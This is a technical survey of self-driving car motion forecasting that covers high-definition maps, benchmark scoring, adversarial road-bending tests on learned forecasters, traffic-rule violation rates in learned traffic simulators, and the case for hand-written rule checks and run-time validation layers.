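# Combining learned motion prediction with rule-based map and traffic-control components in self-driving cars

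## Forecasting, maps and traffic rules in a self-driving car

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. It has to estimate where nearby people and vehicles will be several seconds from now, because stopping, merging and turning all take that long. Developers now mostly use a forecaster for this, which is a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic. It outputs several possible future paths for each road user, with a probability for each path.

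An ordinary neural network has no built-in constraint that prevents it from producing a path across a pavement or through a red light. Engineers therefore add non-learned components, which apply the road map and traffic rules using hand-written rules or equations instead of behaviour fitted to data. These components are used to correct forecasts of other road users and to check the path that the car itself is about to follow. A forecast of an illegal turn can be accurate, because other road users sometimes break the law, but an illegal turn in the car's own path is nearly always a fault.

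### From sensors to steering

Developers have usually built the software as a chain of separate modules. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, date this practice to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US defence research agency. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A localisation module compares the recordings with a stored map to find the car's position and heading. Perception detects objects, classifies them as vehicles, pedestrians and so on, and estimates their positions and speeds. Tracking links these detections over time to build a short history for each road user, and the forecaster extends the histories into the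 future. The planner uses the forecasts and the map to choose the car's trajectory, and control turns that trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Perception errors also affect the forecaster. If perception loses a pedestrian behind a van, the forecaster has no recent history to extend. Research benchmarks mostly hide this problem because they supply clean histories, as Wang and colleagues point out. The best-known example is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). Its tracks were produced offline, with software that could use the whole recording, including what happened later. A car on the road can't do this, so published accuracy figures describe forecasters on better input than they would get in service.

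*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three layers. Path planning finds a route from origin to destination, behaviour planning deals with uncertain situations, often using probabilistic decision models, and motion planning determines the detailed movement. Path planning in modular systems relies mostly on hand-written rules, which adapt poorly to the variety of real roads.

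A planner sometimes needs the forecaster to predict improbable movements. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues, 2020) sketches a junction where another vehicle keeps clear of the self-driving car in all of its most probable futures. The only future that matters to the planner is an improbable one, in which the vehicle makes an illegal left turn across the car's route.

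### What the map holds

The stored map is usually a high-definition map, which records individual lanes, whereas an ordinary navigation map records roads. Its core is the roadgraph, a machine-readable description of lanes, including their centrelines, boundaries, directions and connections. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a set of driving datasets from the company Argo AI, includes maps of this kind. For each lane segment, they store the left and right boundaries as three-dimensional lines, to the nearest centimetre, and the type of paint on each side. They also record the neighbouring lanes, the segments a vehicle can enter by driving forward, whether the segment lies inside a junction, and which kinds of vehicle may legally use it. The maps also include pedestrian crossings, the drivable area and, for some recordings, the height of the ground.

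Wilson and colleagues define the drivable area as the area where the car could drive without damaging itself, including road shoulders. It doesn't encode traffic law, so a forecast path can stay entirely inside it and still go the wrong way down a one-way street.

The rules also include traffic control, which covers signals, signs, lane closures, the stop arms of school buses and people directing traffic. Some of it, such as a stop sign, changes rarely enough to be put on a map, but much of it changes by the minute and the car has to detect it while driving. The Waymo dataset includes the state of each traffic signal and the lanes that the signal governs. The Argoverse 2 list of map contents doesn't include signals, so a forecaster trained on that data can only infer a red light from other vehicles slowing down and waiting.

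### What the forecaster receives and returns

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the standard form of the task. The forecaster receives the roadgraph and the recent histories of the road users. For each road user, it returns a set of candidate trajectories, typically six, each with a confidence score. Each trajectory is a list of positions at successive times. On the Waymo benchmark, which samples positions ten times a second, the forecaster receives 1.1 seconds of history and predicts the next eight seconds, so each candidate has 80 positions. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of history and requires a six-second forecast. Some older benchmarks required forecasts of only three seconds.

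The forecast includes six candidate paths because a single prediction may average distinct choices. A driver approaching a junction may turn left or right, and the average of those two paths goes straight ahead into whatever is on the far side. Training data is relatively easy to obtain by machine learning standards because recordings show what each road user did next, so nobody has to label them.

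Giving a network a map does not always improve its predictions. When Wilson and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network that made a single prediction, its error after six seconds was 12.71 metres with the map and 8.28 metres without it. More elaborate networks do benefit from a map, as the Waymo dataset figures below show.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual scores measure distance from what really happened. Let $y_t$ be the position that a road user actually occupied at future step $t$, out of $T$ steps, and let $\hat y_{k,t}$ be the position at that step in candidate $k$, out of $K$ candidates. Each candidate has an average displacement error and a final displacement error:

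$$\mathrm{ADE}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{k,t}-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}_k=\lVert \hat y_{k,T}-y_T\rVert$$

The benchmark keeps the smallest value among the candidates and averages it over all road users:

$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_k \mathrm{ADE}_k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}=\min_k \mathrm{FDE}_k$$

(This is the version in *Recover to Predict* (2026). Wang and colleagues first pick the candidate with the best endpoint and then report that candidate's average error, which can come out slightly higher.) The miss rate is the share of the $N$ road users for whom even the best candidate ends too far away:

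$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{minFDE}_i>2\ \mathrm{m}\right]$$

Argoverse 2 uses the two-metre circle. Waymo uses a rectangle that is aligned with the road user's heading and whose size depends on the road user's speed. On nuScenes, a third common benchmark, *GC-GAT* (2025) counts a miss when the gap exceeds two metres at any step, not only the last. Miss rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

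Suppose a car drives straight at 10 metres per second, and a forecasting model predicts six candidate trajectories for the next three seconds. One goes straight but slightly too fast. The other five are nearly identical and run off the road into a shop.

| Candidate | Probability | Gap at 1 s | Gap at 2 s | Gap at 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.05 | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
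| Into the shop (each of five) | 0.19 | 0 m | 5 m | 17 m | 7.3 m | 17 m |

The minADE is 1.0 metre, the minFDE is 1.5 metres, and the forecast does not count as a miss. These are good scores, even though the forecaster put 95 per cent of its probability on a car driving through a shop front. Replacing the five absurd candidates with sensible ones, such as a left turn from the proper lane or a stop for a pedestrian, would not change any of the three scores unless a new candidate came closer to the car's actual path than the first candidate does.

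Some measures do use the probabilities. Argoverse 2 ranks entries by the Brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best candidate. In the example that gives 1.5 + 0.95², or about 2.4. The penalty can never exceed one, and it does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other candidates. Ettinger and colleagues proposed mean average precision, a score that penalizes confident candidates that end in the wrong place. They had found that minADE kept improving as they allowed the forecaster more guesses, regardless of its confidence in them. But this score also treats all candidates outside the target window alike if they have the same confidence, so a legal turn that the driver happened not to take counts against the forecaster as much as a trip into the shop.

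Measured error depends heavily on how many candidate predictions the benchmark counts. The winning entry in the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition had a final error of 4.61 metres with one candidate and 1.36 metres with the best of six. The choice of which six to submit also affects the scores. Knoche and colleagues selected six candidates from the same trained model in two ways. On the Waymo test set, one selection gave a miss rate of 9.0 per cent and a minFDE of 1.33 metres, and the other gave 12.0 per cent and 1.03 metres. The 9.0 per cent miss rate and the 1.03-metre minFDE were each the best in the comparison.

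Training often has the same problem. Khandelwal and colleagues, like many others, use a "winner-takes-all" objective, which compares all the candidates with what happened but corrects the positions in only the closest one. Even unrealistic positions in the others get no correction from that example.

The measures also barely reflect traffic control. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same basic network with different inputs and compared its minADE for vehicles over eight seconds. Adding the roadgraph cut the error from 2.63 to 1.54 metres, and then adding traffic-signal states cut it to 1.52. Signals matter a good deal to a driver at a junction, so the two-centimetre gain probably reflects the measure and the mix of scenes. With six predictions, a network can cover both stopping and going, and one of them will be close to the vehicle's actual path.

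Measuring whether forecasts are realistic requires scores that refer to the map. *Diverse Multiple Trajectory Prediction Using a Two-stage Prediction Network* (2022) reports an off-road rate, the percentage of outputs outside the drivable area, and an off-yaw rate, the percentage of trajectories whose heading disagrees with the nearest lane. The definitions of such scores also vary. *GC-GAT* measures how much of a trajectory lies off the road, while the compliance score in Wang and colleagues uses only the endpoint, so a candidate that cuts across a corner plot and ends on the next street passes. *GC-GAT* matched one of the leading forecasters on minADE with five candidates, but some of its candidates still headed towards the wrong lanes.

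### Where explicit rules can enter

Engineers can bring the map and the traffic rules into this chain at four places.

1. The training objective. Training lowers a number, the loss, and engineers can add a term that raises it whenever a candidate strays from the lanes. The two-stage network of 2022 trains with a "lane loss" of this general kind. The result is a soft constraint, one whose violation costs something but remains possible, and once training ends nothing enforces it.

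2. The forecaster's coordinates or outputs. A position can be a distance along a centreline plus an offset to the side, instead of a point on a flat grid, which makes lane-following the easy thing to express. Khandelwal and colleagues feed their network one chosen centreline per road user, and a planner can request a new forecast along a different one. Alternatively, a wrapper, a non-learned component around the trained model, can delete, bend or reweight the finished candidates and leave the architecture alone. Rules at this stage can be hard constraints, which no output may break.

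3. The planner's choice among trajectories. A planner that compares several options for the car itself can discard the ones that cross a solid line, or mark them down.

4. A run-time checker. This component accepts or rejects the planner's trajectory while the car is driving, and on rejection the car switches to a fallback manoeuvre, a pre-computed safe action such as braking in its lane. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a separate validation layer on board that verifies what the learned model generates.

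Rules in the forecaster mostly concern other people's behaviour, while rules in the planner or the checker concern the car's own. Rules in the training objective can concern either, since some planners are trained networks too. The same rule can help in one component and do harm in another. A checker can sensibly enforce a ban on illegal left turns, but using that ban to filter forecasts would remove the one future that the planner in Khandelwal and colleagues' example needed to account for.

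### Systems that learn from sensors to trajectory

Since about 2023, many developers have moved from separately built modules to end-to-end systems, in which one network is trained to turn sensor data into driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, from 2024, as the turning point, in which a single network replaced the whole stack, including thousands of lines of hand-written code. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites a research system that maps a camera image, a few measurements and a high-level command to a driving action, with no perception or forecasting stage in between.

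Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that most influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate steps and differ from older pipelines mainly in training those steps together to improve the final plan. Their example is UniAD, a network that detects and tracks objects, builds a map, forecasts motion and then plans. Waymo's current model is also trained end to end and outputs objects, roadgraph elements, high-definition maps and predictions of what other road users will do.

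A red-light rule needs a lane, a signal and a path to apply to. If a network outputs only steering and acceleration, engineers have no forecasts of other road users to correct, so they can only shape its training or check its output command. A network that still outputs lanes and candidate trajectories lets a non-learned component work on them much as it would in the older chain.

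## When learned forecasts leave the road or break traffic rules

In ordinary benchmark scenes, good forecasters rarely predict that a vehicle will leave the road. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds on roads unlike those in the training data in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*. They bent the road ahead of the vehicle in recorded scenes and ran the forecasters again. In most scenes, they found a bend that caused the predicted path to leave the road. Other researchers have since run the test on newer forecasters.

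### Bending the road ahead

The scenes came from the first Argoverse dataset, which covers parts of Pittsburgh and Miami. A forecaster receives two seconds of history there and predicts the next three. To alter a scene, Bahari and colleagues first shift and rotate it so that the vehicle sits at the origin and travels along the x-axis. Each map point $s=(s_x,s_y)$ then moves sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it lies:

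$$\tilde s=\big(s_x,\ s_y+f(s_x-b)\big),\qquad f(u)=0\ \text{for}\ u<0$$

With $b$ set to 5 metres, nothing changes behind the vehicle or in the first 5 metres in front of it, so its past path still fits the map. Other vehicles further ahead are shifted along with the road.

The function $f$ can produce a single turn, an S-bend or a road that ripples from side to side. For a single turn it is

$$f(u)=\alpha_2\,u^{\alpha_3}\quad\text{for}\ 0\le u\le\alpha_1,$$

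and beyond $\alpha_1$ the road runs straight at whatever angle it has reached. With $\alpha_1=10$, $\alpha_2=0.002$ and $\alpha_3=3$, the road has moved 2 metres sideways after 10 metres and has turned through about 31 degrees. The S-bend subtracts a delayed copy of the same curve, which brings the road back to its original heading. The ripple is a cosine wave.

A bend that no car could take would prove nothing about the forecaster. Tyre friction can supply a sideways force of at most $\mu m g$, and a curve of radius $R$ requires $mv^2/R$, so the fastest possible speed is

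$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}.$$

Bahari and colleagues use a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.7 and the tightest radius on the altered road. If the vehicle was travelling faster than $v_{\max}$, they slow its recorded history to that speed. The single turn above has a tightest radius of about 13 metres, which allows a speed of about 9 metres per second.

They also ran a rule-based forecaster that follows the lane centre and respects a simple model of how a car steers. It stayed on the road in the altered scenes, so the roads are drivable at the speeds given. This test checks only the scenes, since a path can follow the lane perfectly and still poorly predict what the driver does.

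The last step tries 60 alterations for every scene and forecaster, and keeps the one that puts the largest share of forecast positions off the road. Trying preset values made LaneGCN, a network that represents the map as a graph of connected lanes, fail in 66 per cent of scenes. More elaborate optimisation methods took longer and made it fail in 40 to 45 per cent. Because the search keeps the worst case, the results measure how often a bend exists that makes the forecaster fail, not the chance of failure on a randomly chosen bend.

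| Forecaster | Original scenes: positions off-road | Original scenes: forecasts with any position off-road | Altered scenes: positions off-road | Altered scenes: forecasts with any position off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0% | 1% | 23% | 66% |
| WIMP | 0% | 1% | 22% | 63% |
| DATF | 1% | 2% | 43% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Khandelwal and colleagues proposed the WIMP network. DATF did worst on the altered scenes, although its training objective encourages forecasts to stay on the road. Each figure is based on one candidate trajectory per scene. For LaneGCN, this is the most probable candidate. WIMP and DATF give no probabilities, so Bahari and colleagues used the candidate closest to the true path, which favors those two models.

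The models made few off-road forecasts on the original scenes, and over 90 per cent of those came from errors in the dataset's map of the drivable area, so the true rate was close to zero. The figures for the altered scenes include scenes where an off-road forecast is very unlikely, such as those where the vehicle is standing still. Excluding these raises the share of scenes with an off-road forecast to 81 per cent for LaneGCN, 82 for WIMP and 99 for DATF.

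The three networks partly share this weakness. Scenes that Bahari and colleagues built to make LaneGCN fail also made DATF fail 82 per cent of the time and WIMP 61 per cent.

To check whether such roads exist, the team took 20,000 map squares, each 200 metres across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, using the public map OpenStreetMap. They then retrieved the ten squares most similar to a given altered scene and ran LaneGCN on them. Its forecasts left the road at some of these places, including South Street in New York, and stayed on it at others. The team reports no failure rate for the real locations, so it is unclear how common such places are.

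After ten more training passes through a mixture of original and altered scenes, LaneGCN left the road in 46 per cent of altered scenes, down from 66, and the share of off-road positions fell from 23 to 14 per cent. Its average final error on the original scenes stayed at 2.98 metres. The remaining failures occurred on the same three kinds of bend that the retraining scenes included.

### Why the forecasts run straight on

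Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, and a bend with a radius of 30 metres begins 5 metres ahead. A forecaster that simply extends the past motion puts the car 30 metres further along a straight line after three seconds. That is 25 metres beyond the start of the bend. Measured from the centre of the bend's circle, the forecast position lies at

$$\sqrt{25^2+30^2}\approx 39\ \text{metres},$$

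which is about 9 metres outside the lane centre. The error is small at first, 0.4 metres after one second and 3.5 metres after two. Nothing about the bend is difficult for the driver, because $\sqrt{0.7\times 9.8\times 30}$ gives a limit of about 14 metres per second.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks do something close to this extrapolation. In the training data, they found that the history alone usually held enough information about the future. A car on a straight road mostly carries on, and a car in a turn has already begun to turn. A network can therefore reach a low training error while making little use of the map. The history alone is not enough in the altered scenes, because the bend begins after the history ends.

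They offer this as a hypothesis, and their direct evidence is one example scene in which LaneGCN followed the past motion before retraining and the road afterwards. The hypothesis is consistent with the Waymo results of Ettinger and colleagues, in which adding the roadgraph cut the average error by more than a metre. A network can use the map enough to reduce its average error and still rely on past motion when the two disagree.

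The network may also be misreading the map, rather than ignoring it, because the rippled roads look unlike anything in its training data. The failures at real locations count somewhat against this explanation. The test may also make the networks look worse than they would on a real road of the same shape. Drivers often brake before they reach a sharp bend, which may give the network a clue, but the test adds the bend afterwards and slows the whole history evenly, so that clue is missing.

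### Newer forecasters on the same test

The problem persists in networks newer than those of 2020. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested HPTR, a newer transformer-based forecaster, on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. Altering the scenes raised the share of trajectories with at least one off-road position from 1.5 to 66 per cent, matching LaneGCN's result on the older dataset. The share of off-road positions rose from 0.35 to 26 per cent.

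Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, tested two other newer forecasters, Wayformer and AutoBots, with a different measure. Let $\phi$ be the distance from a position to the edge of the drivable area, positive outside and negative inside, and let $m$ be a small safety margin. For $M$ candidates of $T$ positions each, the score is

$$\text{Offroad}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(\phi(y^i_t)+m,\ 0\big).$$

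The score is a sum of metres over every position, averaged over the candidates, so it has no upper limit and is not a percentage.

| Forecaster (no added road penalties) | Dataset | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 2.73 | 8.89 |
| AutoBots | nuScenes | 1.93 | 4.69 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 4.16 |
| AutoBots | Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 1.19 |

Suppose the road in the bend example is a single lane 3.6 metres wide with no shoulder, and forecasts are scored at ten positions per second with no safety margin. The straight-on forecast then leaves the lane after about 1.6 seconds, and its distances from the lane edge add up to about 51 over the three seconds. If the other five candidates stay on the road, the score is 51 divided by 6, or 8.5. A score of 4 or 8 may therefore come from one candidate far off the road or from slight departures by all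 six.

Rahimi and Alahi averaged over different kinds and strengths of bend, whereas Bahari and colleagues kept the worst one, so Rahimi and Alahi's increases should be smaller. They still range from a factor of 2.4 for AutoBots on nuScenes to a factor of 6 for Wayformer on Argoverse 2. Penalizing off-road paths during training lowered all of these scores, but none reached zero.

On Argoverse 2, Wayformer was more accurate than AutoBots, with an average error (minADE) of 0.87 metres against 0.92, but worse at keeping its forecasts on the road. Its off-road score was more than twice as high on original scenes and three and a half times as high on altered ones. The same ordering holds on nuScenes.

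### Violation rates in learned traffic models

Researchers have measured rule violations in most detail in the learned traffic models that developers use for simulation. These models are closely related to forecasters, since they train on the same recordings and receive the same roadgraph. They move every road user forward in short steps, and each step is an input to the next, so a small early error can lead to a larger one later.

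Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, gave four such models one second of Waymo history and had them generate the next eight. They counted a moving vehicle as off-road if any corner of it crossed the road edge, and counted a signal violation if a vehicle ran a red light or stayed stopped when its direction had a green light. As a baseline, they applied the same rules to a replay of the human drivers' recorded behavior.

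| Source of the traffic | Moving road users that go off-road | Scenes with an off-road vehicle | Scenes with a signal violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of human drivers | 1.6% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| GUMP | 3.8% | 26.9% | 32.7% |
| SMART | 2.5% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 2.5% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| R1Sim | 2.2% | 16.3% | 36.6% |

SMART chooses each half-second of movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model chooses words. CAT-K and R1Sim further train models of this kind on their own simulated traffic, and R1Sim uses hand-written rewards to do so.

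In the replay row, one scene in seven contains a human-driven vehicle that the rules count as off-road. Some of this must come from sensor noise and from the map itself. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, describes the KITScenes dataset, in which the mapped lanes do not always cover the full paved width. The gap between a model and the replay is therefore more useful than the model's raw rate. For off-road driving, the gap is 2 to 5 percentage points of scenes in the three best models. The models fail much more clearly on signals, where the gap is 12 to 18 points across all four.

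Wrong-way driving is rarer than off-road driving or signal violations. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also let CAT-K continue 15,000 starting scenes 32 times each, and a rule-based program labelled every step of every vehicle. It marked about 13 per cent of the steps as abnormal. Wrong-way driving made up 2.5 per cent of the abnormal steps, or about 0.3 per cent of all steps, compared with about 1.6 per cent for off-road driving and about 2 per cent for signal violations.

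These rates depend heavily on the definition. Under the official Waymo evaluator, which counts all valid road users including stationary ones, SMART and CAT-K go off-road in 12.5 per cent of cases, against 2.5 per cent in the table. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) instead measures the fraction of predicted positions outside the drivable area. *Apollo World* (2026), which evaluates generated traffic, counts a vehicle as off-road when its centre is more than 4 metres from the nearest lane centreline.

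Each measure gives a different result for the straight-on forecast from the bend example. For a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide in the same 3.6-metre lane, the front corner crosses the edge after about 1.0 second. The centre crosses it after about 1.6 seconds, which puts half of the 30 positions off-road. It passes the 4-metre limit after 2.1 seconds.

### Counting red lights

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, an annual contest for learned traffic models, added a traffic-light measure in 2025. According to Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, it tracks whether a vehicle runs a red light and contributes 5 per cent of the total score, against 25 per cent for going off-road. SMART scored 0.981 on the traffic-light measure and 0.950 on the off-road measure, and their further-trained version of SMART scored 0.982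 and 0.955.

The 0.981 score measures realism, so it does not mean 98 per cent compliance. Each entrant submits 32 simulated versions of a scene, and the evaluator calculates how probable the recorded behaviour is, given those versions. If the recorded driver stopped at the light and 31 of the 32 simulated drivers did too, the score is close to 31/32. If the recording shows the driver running the light, whether the driver really did or the data is mislabelled, a model scores better when its simulated drivers run it too.

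Models that stay on the road or break fewer traffic rules can score lower on realism. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise put the recorded human car over the road boundary, and a model that stayed on the road scored well below one that did not. Wang, Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale when they used a learned evaluator to steer CAT-K away from bad moves. Its red-light violation rate under the official evaluator fell from 3.5 to 2.3 per cent, but its overall realism score dropped from 0.765 to 0.719.

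The leaderboard cannot show whether models have become better at traffic lights over the years, because older entries have no traffic-light score. To compare older and newer entries under the 2025 weights, *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) assumes a perfect traffic-light score for the older ones.

The traffic-signal labels are a bigger problem. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7 per cent of signal states in the dataset are missing or unknown, mainly because the recording car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach. Some of the remaining labels are wrong, since at least one vehicle appears to run a red light within nine seconds in 15.7 per cent of scenes with signals, far more than happens on real roads.

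Yan and colleagues re-estimated the signal states from the vehicles' movements. A car that crosses the stop line at speed suggests a green light, and the standard layout of American signals limits which movements can have green together. With the new labels the share fell to 2.9 per cent. Part of that fall results from the method itself, which uses the vehicles' behaviour to choose the colour. But in a simulated junction, where the true signals were known, the method got 96 to 98 per cent of the states right.

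A network trained on the raw labels is therefore given examples of traffic crossing against red in about one signalised scene in six, and no signal for most lanes. This may partly explain why signal states improved the accuracy of Ettinger and colleagues' network by only two centimetres, and why the traffic models break signals much more often than they leave the road. The raw labels probably also inflate the 20.7 per cent that Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured for human drivers.

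Even with correct labels, many red-light counts depend on how the test treats a car that is crossing as the signal changes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a manual check of 110 violations by a driving policy trained entirely in simulation. In about 84 per cent, the light changed after the car had already crossed the stop line. Training penalised touching the line on red, whereas the test simulator, CARLA, also penalised a car that was past the line but not yet fully inside the junction. Planners for the car itself do run red lights as well. The untreated planner in *RedLight-VLA* (2026) did so 7.3 per cent of the time.

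### Which conditions raise the rates

The sharpness of a bend matters most for whether forecasts leave the road. When Bahari and colleagues limited how strongly the search could bend the road, LaneGCN's forecasts left it in 8 per cent of scenes at the mildest of five settings, 35 per cent at the next, and 66 per cent at the strongest. Forecasts left the road more often on left bends than on right ones, perhaps because the dataset is imbalanced between the two. Repeated changes of direction also raise the off-road rate. For HPTR, Abouelazm and colleagues measured rates of 29.5 per cent on single turns, 51.5 per cent on S-bends and 61 per cent on rippled roads.

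Learned forecasts are also weak on rare manoeuvres. Argoverse 2 has U-turns in its validation data but none in its training data. On left U-turns, the best of HPTR's six candidate forecasts ended 20.2 metres from the true position on average, compared with 1.7 metres over all scenes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues report that CAT-K's vocabulary similarly has few sharply curved movements, so in tight turns the model often selects an unsuitable one and the vehicle ends up off the road or in the wrong lane.

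CAT-K's share of abnormal behaviour grew as its simulations went on, and a poor starting state worsened the problem. In one example, a vehicle that began in an odd position drifted into the oncoming lane.

Further training on recorded behaviour did little to reduce these failures. CAT-K, which learns to return to the recorded path after straying from it, went off-road in 19.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 19.1 per cent for SMART. R1Sim's hand-written rewards lowered the off-road rate to 16.3 per cent, within two percentage points of the human replay, but its rate of signal violations stayed at 36.6 per cent.

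## Why add components that are not learned

Engineers who add hand-written rules to a trained driving system usually rely on four premises:

- Trained models fail in rare scenes that test sets miss.
- People can read a written rule and test it.
- They can change the rule for a new city or a new law without retraining a network.
- A rule goes wrong in different places from the network, so it catches some of the network's mistakes.

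Each premise is true only within limits, and the last has the tightest limits.

### Rare scenes

Suppose a dangerous kind of scene comes up once in every 100,000 miles. A test set covering 10,000 miles has about a one-in-ten chance of containing one, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet about 20 each week. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already drives millions of miles a week, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Opponents of hand-written rules also accept that rare events matter. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that a car can drive safely for a year and then have one failure that stops a whole programme.

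Written rules can help when a scene is rare because the road has an unusual shape. "Stay between the lane boundaries" still applies there, and Bahari and colleagues' rule-based lane follower stayed on the bent roads where the networks failed. When the event itself is unusual, the rule may be wrong or may not cover it. For example, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, where a check for lane position and collisions could allow the car to drive past. For such cases, Waymo relies on a learned model that interprets images and language and can prompt the car to turn around.

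### Reading, testing and editing

A red-light rule can be stated in one sentence: if the signal for the car's lane is red and the car has not yet crossed the stop line, its trajectory must not cross that line. Engineers can test each part of the rule, including the case where the signal changes just as the car reaches the line. GM's *Compound AI* makes the same point about whole modules, which engineers can validate one at a time, but it rates modular systems poorly at handling new places and situations.

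A large collection of rules is much harder to check. Chris Urmson heads Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries and uses written rules itself. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024), he warns that developers who patch rules onto a network's output one by one will end up with an "unmaintainable quagmire of code".

Networks are also easier to inspect than they used to be. Elluswamy says that Tesla's network can output detected vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries alongside its driving commands, and can describe a scene in words, so engineers can trace a bad action to a misread scene. The robotaxi developer Motional worked with MIT researchers on a tool that translates a driving network's internal logic into human concepts. Such tools help engineers diagnose errors, but they don't constrain the network's driving. A network can correctly detect a red light and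 still output a path across the stop line, while a rule makes the path depend on the detected light.

Rules are easy to edit for local traffic law. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. A rule can encode that difference as one condition attached to an area of the map. A network trained mostly elsewhere needs examples from New York, or some extra input that identifies the local law. Aurora uses rules for what Urmson calls "invariants", such as stopping at red lights, and its system learns the rest of its driving from expert drivers.

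A component takes longer to change when other software depends on it. Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving company Waabi, said at a Scale AI event that even a very small change to a hand-tuned modular system takes "almost a quarter or more" to reach production, because engineers have to retune every later module. The argument that rules are quick to edit therefore applies best to a rule at the end of the chain, where no later module needs retuning.

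Learned systems can also adapt quickly to new places. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British developer Wayve, says journalists were riding in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. Elluswamy says Tesla had no data from China when it first shipped its software there. These results are impressive, but a smooth drive through a new city is weak evidence that the car obeys local laws.

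### Whether the errors really differ

Tesla puts two chips in each car, each with a copy of the neural networks, and the copies cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip but much less against a misread scene, because two copies of a network that receive similar camera images will probably make the same mistakes.

A written rule works differently from a learned model, but it may depend on the same inputs. If perception reports a red light as green, the planner may drive through it, and a rule that uses the reported colour will allow it. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, yet in its 2025 account one learned component, the World Decoder, produces both the car's trajectories and the signals for validating them. The layer's value depends on how often it fails in the same scenes as the driving system it checks, and neither of Waymo's accounts gives a figure for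 that.

### What a hard constraint guarantees

Let $C(m,s)$ be the set of outputs that satisfy a rule, given the true map $m$ and the true positions $s$ of the car and other road users. The software has only estimates of these, $\hat m$ and $\hat s$. Correct code guarantees that the output $y$ satisfies

$$y\in C(\hat m,\hat s),$$

and the rule holds on the real road only if the estimates are right in the respects that matter to it. A hard constraint therefore guarantees that the output satisfies the rule provided that the map, the tracked position and the code are right. A red-light rule also needs the right signal colour.

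The centre of a car 1.8 metres wide, in a lane 3.6 metres wide, can be up to 0.9 metres from the lane's centreline before a side crosses the boundary. If the mapped centreline is off by 0.2 metres, the car's estimated position is off by 0.3 metres, and the two errors add up, a path that the code places exactly at the limit is really 1.4 metres from the centreline. The car is then half a metre over the boundary, even though the code worked as written.

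Engineers can allow for this by tightening the limit. If the combined error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, they require the offset $d$ from the centreline to satisfy $|d|\le 0.9-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the car can move 0.4 metres to either side of the centreline. In a lane 2.8 metres wide, the same 0.5-metre margin leaves it no room to move.

The guarantee also covers only what the rule requires, so a drivable-area rule does not prevent wrong-way driving. When the output is a forecast of another driver's motion, the rule constrains only the forecast, and the driver can still leave the lane.

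### Rejecting a plan and deleting a forecast

Wrongly deleting a forecast can be much more harmful than wrongly rejecting the car's own plan, because the planner no longer allows for a danger that is still there. Wrongly rejecting the plan usually makes the trip slower and less comfortable, because the car brakes or stays in its lane unnecessarily.

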